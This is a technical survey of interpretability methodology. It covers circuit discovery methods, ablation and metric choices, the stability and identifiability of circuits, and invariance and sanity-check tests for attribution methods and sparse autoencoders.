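Suppose Y is the logit for "Ann" minus the logit for "Ben". If Y falls from 3 to 1, the edge has a score of −2, and the analyst has a reason to keep the edge.

Measuring every edge on every prompt takes many runs. ACDC, an early automatic method, works backwards from the output and permanently removes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates scores for all edges at once by multiplying gradients by the differences between clean and corrupted activations. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several points between clean and corrupted activations, much as integrated gradients does for inputs. With either method, the analyst then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

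Finally, the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit to measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour. A second test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest intact, to check whether the behaviour disappears.

### How each setting changes the result

| Setting | How it can change the circuit |
|---|---|
| Ablation type | It determines what information an edge loses |
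| Corrupted inputs | An edge scores zero if it carries the same value on both inputs |
| Metric | Some metrics compare two answers, others the whole output distribution |
| Threshold | It determines how many edges remain |
| Prompts | Different sentence templates can use different edges |
| Order of removal | Each removal changes the effect of the next |
| Unit of removal | Removing a whole node cuts all its edges at once |

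The ablation type matters because a component can carry several kinds of information. Zero ablation deletes all of it, while mean ablation and resample ablation, which substitutes the component's value from another prompt, delete only what varies between prompts.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that the choice of ablation changes which edges seem necessary in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program rather than trained. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling leaves that edge's value unchanged, so the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation deletes the positions and breaks the program. An earlier study ran three discovery algorithms with resampling but scored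 them against the circuit that zero ablation requires, and they seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly.

The ablation type affects what question a circuit answers, as the baseline does in feature attribution. On IOI, if everything outside the circuit is zero-ablated, the circuit has to include the components that make the model predict a name rather than some other word. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that prediction, because every sentence calls for a name, so the circuit only has to include the components that choose between names. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds another option, replacing a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

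The order of removal can also change the circuit, though it isn't meant to be part of the question. In the earlier example of two units, A and B, that each copy the input, the search keeps whichever unit it tries to remove last. Scoring each edge separately avoids this dependence on order, but it can miss units that back each other up. Removing either A or B alone has no effect, so both would score zero and the analyst would drop both.

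### Faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues also showed how much the final test of a circuit depends on the ablation settings. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination of these settings. The best known of them had found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names.

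Miller and colleagues reran that test with small changes. Scores were substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated every token position instead of only the positions that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

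The circuit's score also depended on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. The original researchers had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores for their circuit. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. An average near 100% can therefore hide large errors in opposite directions.

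The software paper *CircuitKIT* (2026) shows the same sensitivity in twelve circuits from several families of language models. Every circuit recovered at least 91% of the model's performance under resampling, but scores ranged from 24% to 100% under zero ablation. The two tests require the circuit to do different shares of the model's computation, so the low scores don't show that the resampling results were wrong.

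### Every explanation of a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can count every circuit instead of relying on a search. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. It ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, it listed the ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. There were 535.8 such interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

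They also worked in reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so they looked for groups of neurons whose activations could stand for those steps. In an intervention test, they changed a step in the algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network. A match passed only if both gave the same output every time. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with at least one for each algorithm. This count leaves out any mapping that a broader one already covered.

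The second result is more troubling. In the example with units A and B, interventions ruled out the incomplete circuits. Here the mappings have already passed every intervention the criterion requires, yet they still differ on which algorithm the network runs and where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. The circuit-first counts include only the sparser circuits, so the true totals are higher. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't leave just one either.

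By contrast, when a network was trained on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and changed little after that. Méloux and colleagues had expected a decline because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity. The number of explanations also depends on the behaviour being explained. Apart from noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can pass the test by getting four answers right.

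Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might not have this problem, since these models differ so much from toy networks and tasks. But they argue that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears with scale. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, examined only its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

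### Circuits as statistical estimates

Nobody can list all the circuits in a real language model, but researchers can measure how much the reported circuit varies. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the circuit as an estimate computed from a sample of prompts. An edge's true importance is its average score over all prompts of the relevant kind. The analyst estimates this average from a finite sample and then applies a cutoff, so small errors in the scores can change which edges are included in the circuit.

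In GPT-2 small, an edge's exact score varied across prompts with a standard deviation of about half its average. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation adds a good deal of noise.

One study drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts, with replacement, and reran circuit discovery on each. It compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33. The index averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was about 0.8 when the study generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

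Changing the method had larger effects. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of EAP gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges on a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt. The most typical circuit had 28 edges and shared three of them with a 10-edge circuit (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so this error rate gave no reason to prefer one of those six to another.

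For IOI in the same model, the overlap between circuits fell as low as 0.07, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. None of them is a good explanation, so their differences aren't evidence that IOI has several good explanations.

Méloux and colleagues stress that some instability may come from small samples or crude approximations, so instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. A later paper, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), supports this. Its method, CEAP, gives more consistent circuits than EAP-IG across samples of 1,000 prompts and is about equally faithful. The paper also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so it analyses each template separately; pooling them could produce a circuit that doesn't describe any of them.

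Some circuits are also quite stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its search with three seeds and different subsets of the data, and the Jaccard index stayed between 0.8 and 1. The circuits in *CircuitKIT* scored 0.80 to 0.92 across seeds. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. However, agreement across seeds is an easier test than agreement across methods. The *CircuitKIT* circuits agreed across seeds even though their scores under zero ablation varied widely.

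### Varying seven settings at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Using GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, Mahale varied seven settings: discovery method, ablation type, corrupted inputs, metric, threshold, prompt version and random seed. Mahale took every option from a published implementation and registered the plan before running the main experiment.

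The plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven discovery methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 gave no circuit that met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. If n_c of the N combinations give statement c, this rate is

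F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour is located in the early layers and the circuit is widely distributed. The second most common (28.5%) was that the behaviour is located in the late layers and the circuit is sparse. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was only 0.04.

| What is held fixed | Pairs that differ |
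|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, comparing only the layers | 27.1% |

Rerunning the analysis with new seeds, which here changed the sample of prompts, would have revealed almost none of the disagreement. Of the seven settings, fixing the metric reduced the disagreement most. Circuit size explains much more of it, but isn't counted as a setting because it results from the others. An analyst who keeps 10 edges will describe a different circuit from one who keeps 10,000.

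The 27% is an average, and the results varied widely with circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, but this agreement means little because random circuits of those sizes always did too. At each of the smaller sizes, 34% to 58% of pairs disagreed.

Circuit size also distorts the comparison with random circuits. Over the whole pool, random circuits disagreed less often than discovered circuits of the same sizes (67.7% against 73.2%), because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every head and feedforward layer and so always produce the same statement. At a fixed size, discovered circuits disagreed about the layers in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random ones. Discovery therefore finds some real structure, but not enough to make two analysts agree.

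These figures come from one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it. The overall rate also depends on which combinations of settings produced a circuit. Combinations using comprehensiveness, a metric that measures the damage from removing the circuit, almost always did, while those using the other three metrics failed in 63% to 78% of cases. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

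### A rule for accepting claims

Mahale proposes that a regulator accept a claim only if enough defensible analyses support it. The analyst first lists the settings that a competent person could defend, with a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. After running all the combinations, the analyst computes the share that gives the most common statement. For a tolerance α, the claim passes if

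max_c n_c / N ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the combinations must agree. The IOI claim falls well short, at 41.1%. A much vaguer statement about which part of the prompt mattered, with only two possible values, also falls short, at 72.9%.

The rule is practical because a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are correct. But the methods could all agree and still be wrong if they have the same bias. An analyst could also raise the share of methods that agree by adding several close variants of a favoured method to the list, and any statement that is vague enough will pass.

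The rule also counts every disagreement against the claim, even when the settings correspond to different questions. A circuit for choosing between two names needn't match a circuit for the whole task of producing the right name. An analyst could avoid this by stating the ablation type and corrupted inputs in the claim and varying only the other settings. For the IOI claim, fixing the ablation type left 70.1% of pairs in disagreement, and fixing the corrupted inputs left 70.9%. Fixing both therefore wouldn't have been enough to support the claim, unless it reduced disagreement far more than fixing either one.

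### Can different circuits do the same thing?

Low overlap between circuits is less worrying if circuits with different edges carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

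Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency, although the circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average Jaccard index was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and only 0.39 for circuits from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that ACDC had found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 on the others, which is 97% as much. The gain on the other bands was at least 81% as large in every model. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

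The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task where the model must copy from the prompt when given one cue and recall a memorised answer when given another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

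Looser testing may account for some of the apparent quality of circuits in other studies, because it can make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Many studies keep all of a node's outgoing edges if the circuit uses any of them. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the common core this way, its accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the selected edges.

Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable. They were right about equally often, but not on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, which is barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

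This reply is weaker than it seems, because many of the GPT-2 circuits didn't do the task. The smallest were right on about 51% of prompts, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, so there is no reason to expect their answers to agree. By contrast, the copying circuits in the four larger Pythia models each kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. But Bayat Makou and colleagues' figure for agreement on individual prompts, 78% to 93%, is also weak evidence, because two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance. Their case rests mainly on the common edges and on how well the other edges transfer.

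The studies also differ in what they vary and measure. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the input words, kept the discovery method, metric and ablation type fixed for their main results, and measured whether the circuits performed equally well. Mahale changed the analysis and measured whether the circuits led to the same statement. Both results can hold because a model may have one copying mechanism that many sets of edges capture well enough, while a statement about which layers those edges lie in may still depend on the analyst's choices. Equal performance makes a circuit usable for predicting the behaviour, but it isn't enough to support a claim about location.

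A summary of a circuit can also be more stable than its edges. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds circuits of SAE latents and averages the latents' directions into steering vectors. Across resamples of the examples, the edges had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, while the steering vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, present the strongest evidence that circuits can differ in more than their details. They looked for subgraphs of GPT-2 that perform IOI with every other edge set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two of these subgraphs, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, got every answer right but shared only 96 edges.

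This shows that each set of edges can do the task, but not that the intact model uses both. Removing the first set leaves 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%. Either the 96 shared edges are vital, or the second set works only when the rest of the network is switched off. Chen and colleagues reject an essential core, partly because they found a subgraph with three edges and could still find good alternatives after excluding any one of those edges.

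### Certified circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against one source of variation, the choice of examples. The method runs any discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability p, and counts how often each component appears in the resulting circuits. A component is included if its share of appearances is above a threshold τ and excluded if it is below 1 − τ. Components in between are labelled undecided and also left out of the final circuit.

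They prove that, with 99.9% confidence in their experiments, none of the definite decisions would change if someone added, deleted or replaced up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, which the brackets mean is rounded down, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting 90% of the examples each time would raise it to five, but the discovery algorithm would then have much less data. With larger data sets, the guarantees covered up to 59 changes. Reusing computations between subsets kept the compute for 1,000 runs to about 2.4 times that of one.

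The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. The first two rows below are for the image classifier ResNet-101 and the last two are for GPT-2 small. The researchers found the image circuits on ImageNet and also tested them on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard photographs. Size is the share of neurons or edges kept at the best accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
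|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Later year | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The image results look better than they are. The full classifier gets only 7% on ImageNet-A, so a circuit that gets 94% is not reproducing the classifier's behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested the circuit for each class only on images of that class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. They suggest that certification removes neurons that respond to irrelevant cues, and their pictures support this. For "digital watch", the undecided neurons mostly responded to hands and wrists. The language results are easier to interpret, because the circuits matched the model's accuracy with far fewer edges.

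The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. Switching from mean to zero ablation, or from one metric to another, may produce a different certified circuit. The guarantee also doesn't remove ties between backup components. If an algorithm always examines unit A before unit B, it will drop A and keep B on every subset of the data, and the method will certify that B belongs in the circuit and A doesn't. If the choice varies from subset to subset, both units may end up undecided, in which case the certified circuit will contain neither.

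## How to test whether a finding is invariant

Changes of description, settings of an estimator and choices that set the question each need a different kind of test.

### The procedure

1. Write down the claim, the site in the network that it concerns, and the transformations it should survive.
2. For each exact symmetry, such as a rotation of the residual stream, transform the finished weights and confirm that the outputs stay the same.
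3. Rerun the whole analysis on the transformed model, from collecting activations to the final statement. The result should agree with the original to numerical precision.
4. For each estimation choice, such as a seed or a sample size, rerun the analysis with several values and report the spread.
5. For each choice that sets the question, such as a baseline or an ablation type, report the choice with the answer.

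A claim should name the site it applies to, because the permitted changes differ between sites. Yao and colleagues point out that analysts often take a direction from one layer and use it at another just because both layers have the same number of coordinates. Nothing guarantees that the direction means the same thing at the second layer.

The test should transform the weights after training, not before. Singh's experiments with Adam showed that a rotated starting point can lead to a different trained function, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) concludes that no standard optimizer is equivariant to the reparameterizations of a transformer. A retrained model could therefore give a different finding even if the interpretability method is sound. The same paper found that the relative scale of paired weight matrices, such as a head's query and key matrices, varies among eleven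 released models, so differences of scale between coordinate systems are common in real models.

Testing whether two models give the same outputs requires a tolerance, because computers round. *Same Function, Different Gradients* checks the outputs of every transformed model before comparing anything else. The largest change in any logit was 0.006 in GPT-2 medium and below 0.0001 in the other models. The top prediction changed in only one test, on a layer of GPT-2 large, at about one position in 2,000. Rounding can also reorder two heads whose scores are nearly tied, so comparing scores is better than comparing rankings.

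Estimation choices have no exact answer to compare results with, so the analyst reports how often the finding recurs, such as how often a latent reappears across seeds or a circuit across settings. Listing the settings in advance prevents the analyst from dropping inconvenient ones later. Karasan fixed the main plan in a public file before the reported analyses and recorded later controls in separate files, so readers can tell planned tests from exploratory ones.

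Joshi and colleagues object that symmetry requirements don't explain how a violation leads to a concrete failure. An analyst can partly answer this objection by continuing the rerun up to the decision someone will make, as Karasan did for retrieved passages.

### A worked run in an attention head

Suppose an attention head's value vectors have two coordinates. An analyst has a steering vector v = (1, 1) and a probe w = (1, 1) in this space, and claims that v and w point in the same direction and that adding v raises the probe's reading by 2.

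Value space permits any invertible change of coordinates, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) also notes, so both claims should still hold after such a change if they are about the function the model computes. The analyst applies diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate of every value vector, and halves the output weights that multiply this coordinate. If a value vector is (3, 4) and the weights for one output are (1, 2), the result is 3 + 8 = 11. After the change, the vector is (6, 4), the weights are (0.5, 2), and the result is still 11.

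The steering vector becomes (2, 1), and the probe's weights become (0.5, 1) to keep its readings the same.

| Quantity | Before | After | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head's output | 11 | 11 | Same function |
| Probe's reading of v | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Passes |
| Cosine of v and w | 2/(√2 · √2) = 1 | 2/(√5 · √1.25) = 0.8 | Fails |

The analyst can report the reading as a property of the function, but not the cosine, because the cosine depends on how the first coordinate is scaled. If the change multiplies that coordinate by c instead of 2, the cosine is 2c/(c² + 1), which is about 0.2 for c = 10.

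One transformation that changes a finding is enough to show that it isn't invariant, but a finding that survives one transformation may still change under another. For example, doubling both coordinates would have given (2, 2) and (0.5, 0.5), whose cosine is still 1. The analyst should therefore try several transformations that the architecture permits, including ones that stretch some directions more than others.

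The table assumes that refitting the probe would give (0.5, 1). Yao and colleagues note that a common penalty on large probe weights violates this assumption. For example, if the analyst always picks the smallest weights that give v a reading of 2, the probe is (1, 1) in the old coordinates but (0.8, 0.4) in the new ones. The reading for the activation (1, 0), which becomes (2, 0), changes from 1 to 1.6. The cosine stays at 1 because this fitting method always returns a probe parallel to v, so the cosine would pass the test without providing any information about the model. The analyst has to refit the probe because converting the old one by formula would have hidden both problems.

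### Symmetries of the input

The same reasoning applies when a transformation of the input leaves the prediction unchanged. In 2023, Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed two scores for this case. If e(x) is the explanation for input x and G is the symmetry group, the scores are

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(g·x), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g s[e(g·x), g·e(x)]

where |G| is the number of transformations and s measures similarity. For numerical explanations, s is the cosine, and for categories it is the share of entries that match. A perfect explanation scores 1. The invariance score suits a list of influential training examples, and the equivariance score suits a heatmap.

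Consider a model that adds up three pixels, so shifting them around in a circle doesn't affect its output. An attribution method credits each pixel with its value minus a baseline value. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the image (3, 0, 0) gets the map (3, 0, 0), and shifting the image one place shifts the map too. With the baseline (1, 0, 0), the first map is (2, 0, 0). The shifted image should get (0, 2, 0), but it gets (−1, 3, 0). The cosine between these two maps is 0.95, and the equivariance score over all three shifts is 0.97. The score can thus be close to 1 even when a pixel that should get a credit of 0 gets −1.

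Crabbé and van der Schaar tested classifiers that are exactly invariant by design. Convolutional networks classified heartbeat recordings and pictures of clothing, with shifts as the symmetries. Other networks classified molecules, three-dimensional point clouds and film reviews, with reorderings of the atoms, points or words as the symmetries. Molecules and point clouds have too many orderings to try them all, so Crabbé and van der Schaar sampled 50 per example.

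Two attribution methods, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, failed because they used random baselines, which change under the symmetries. Methods that find influential training examples through the model's loss were always invariant. Methods that find them through hidden activations, and methods that detect concepts in those activations, were invariant only at invariant layers.

Averaging repairs an explanation that should be invariant:

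e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g e(g·x)

Transforming x first only changes the order of the terms in this sum, so the average stays the same. In tests with concept detectors on heartbeats and clothing, invariance rose steadily with the number of shifts in the average and became perfect when the average included all of them. With heatmaps, one has to shift each map back before averaging, or the highlighted regions will blur together. In the three-pixel example, this gives (8/3, −1/3, −1/3), the same result as using the baseline (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Averaging therefore in effect replaces the baseline, which also changes the question being asked.

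The scores are harder to interpret when a model is only nearly invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed an image classifier through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant to rotations and reflections while its gradients lost their equivariance. A low score may then come from the model's irregular gradients, not from a fault in the attribution method. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a related test that makes small changes to the input. Its results are hard to interpret for the same reason when the model itself is sensitive to those changes.

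### Explanations must change when the model does

A program that highlights every pixel equally, regardless of the image or network, would get a perfect equivariance score. A method therefore has to respond to changes in what the network computes, as well as pass invariance tests.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compared the heatmaps before and after. The second compared heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels, which had memorised its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They used the image classifier Inception v3 and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

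Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Someone using it to look for a fault in the network could therefore be seeing mainly the outlines in the photograph.

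An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, traced this result for integrated gradients (IG) on handwritten digits to two choices in how the researchers compared the attribution maps. The researchers had ignored the signs of the attributions, and they had included black pixels, which get zero credit from any network when the baseline is black. About 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation between the maps close to 1.

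When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 once they randomized the output layer. Two random vectors multiplied by the same image have a similar correlation, so the remaining correlation comes from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* includes both versions and reports the same effect of keeping the signs, but notes that a bird's outline remains visible in IG maps even after several blocks of layers are randomized. The result of a randomization test can therefore depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to keep the signs.

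*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task also biased the test. A picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit, so a correct map for a trained network may highlight the same pixels as a random network's map. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained two small photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop passed because it highlighted the relevant photograph in the trained network and both photographs in the random one. This shows that the method can respond to the model, but not that it does so reliably on ordinary photographs.

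*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. The first is that the test rewards noise, because its usual measure of image similarity depends on how two maps vary together. A method that returned unrelated random maps would get an excellent score. The second is that randomizing the upper layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map will give it little credit both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that bypass the randomized layers. In ResNet-34, class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomized certain layers, so an accurate explanation should have remained similar too.

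These objections undermine using the test to rank methods, but it can still identify a method whose results don't depend on the model. The objections also suggest that a test of sensitivity should start by measuring how much the outputs changed, just as a test of invariance starts by confirming that they stayed the same.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

The corresponding test for SAEs is whether a dictionary depends on anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. Some random versions had the original weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and some of these kept the trained token embeddings.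 As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, so a token had a different embedding each time it appeared.

A language model described 100 latents from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the descriptions were scored on how well they predicted which tokens activated the latents. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models. A random network still gives each word a consistent starting vector, so a latent that responds to one word is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing.

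Heap and colleagues could distinguish trained networks from random ones with another measure, which was how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there respond to more abstract concepts. In random networks, most latents in later layers still responded to only one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that high description scores are insufficient evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to find any.

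Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made the dictionary random instead. In one control, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

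The nearly random dictionaries' descriptions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for fully trained ones, and they did as well or better at changing one fact about a subject without changing others. But a nearly random dictionary can still have learned a good deal. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction, so training can turn it until its cosine with the concept is about 0.6 while its cosine with its starting direction is still 0.8.

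The completely fixed directions are a stricter control. They did worse than a trained dictionary of the same design on some measures, explaining 58% of the variance compared with 85%, and scoring 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But they matched a trained dictionary on detecting a known concept with a single latent, at 0.70, where chance is 0.50. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will follow a concept by accident. A good detection score is therefore evidence that training found the concept only if it exceeds the score of a random dictionary of the same size.

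Korznikov and colleagues also ran the reverse control, using artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Analysts can use such data to check that a method finds structure that is present, in addition to checking that it doesn't report structure that is absent.

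### Three repairs and what they cost

If a quantity fails an invariance test, the analyst can average it over the arbitrary choice, put the network into a standard form before measuring, or report only quantities that don't depend on the choice.

Averaging is easiest to justify for a small, finite symmetry group, where equal weights treat every transformation alike. Even then, an exact average over the 100 shifts of the clothing images requires 100 explanations per image. In other cases someone has to choose the weights, as with the orders in a Shapley value or the distribution of baselines. For changes of scale, equal weights are impossible, because no probability distribution treats all scale factors alike. In the worked run, the average cosine is 0.9 over the factors 1 and 2 and 0.67 when the factor 10 is added, and neither average is more correct than the other.

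A standard form avoids averaging by always measuring in the same coordinates. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) suggests whitening, which transforms activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. Suppose the two value coordinates in the worked run are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 2, so v becomes (0.5, 1), w becomes (2, 1), and their cosine is 0.8. After the change diag(2, 1), the first standard deviation is 4, so whitening gives the same vectors and cosine.

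The result now depends on the text used to measure the variation. On text where both standard deviations are 1, the cosine would be 1. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the activations hardly vary. It leaves the coordinates free to rotate, so it can't support claims about single neurons. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Satvik Golechha and others that whitening can itself make directions nearly perpendicular. An analyst who finds perpendicular concepts after whitening therefore needs a control, such as random directions whitened the same way.

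Reporting only invariant quantities requires neither weights nor a standard form. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses one such quantity, the product of a head's query and key weights. In the worked run, the corresponding quantity is the probe's reading of 2. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this approach makes some conclusions narrower. The reading shows how strongly the steering vector affects the probe, but not whether the two are "the same direction". That question has no answer in value space until someone chooses how to measure angles there.

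An invariant quantity is the best option when it answers the question. If the question is about angles or distances, a standard form is reasonable as long as you name it and the data used to define it. Averaging makes sense when there is a reason for the weights, such as an actual population of baselines or a symmetry that makes every case equivalent.
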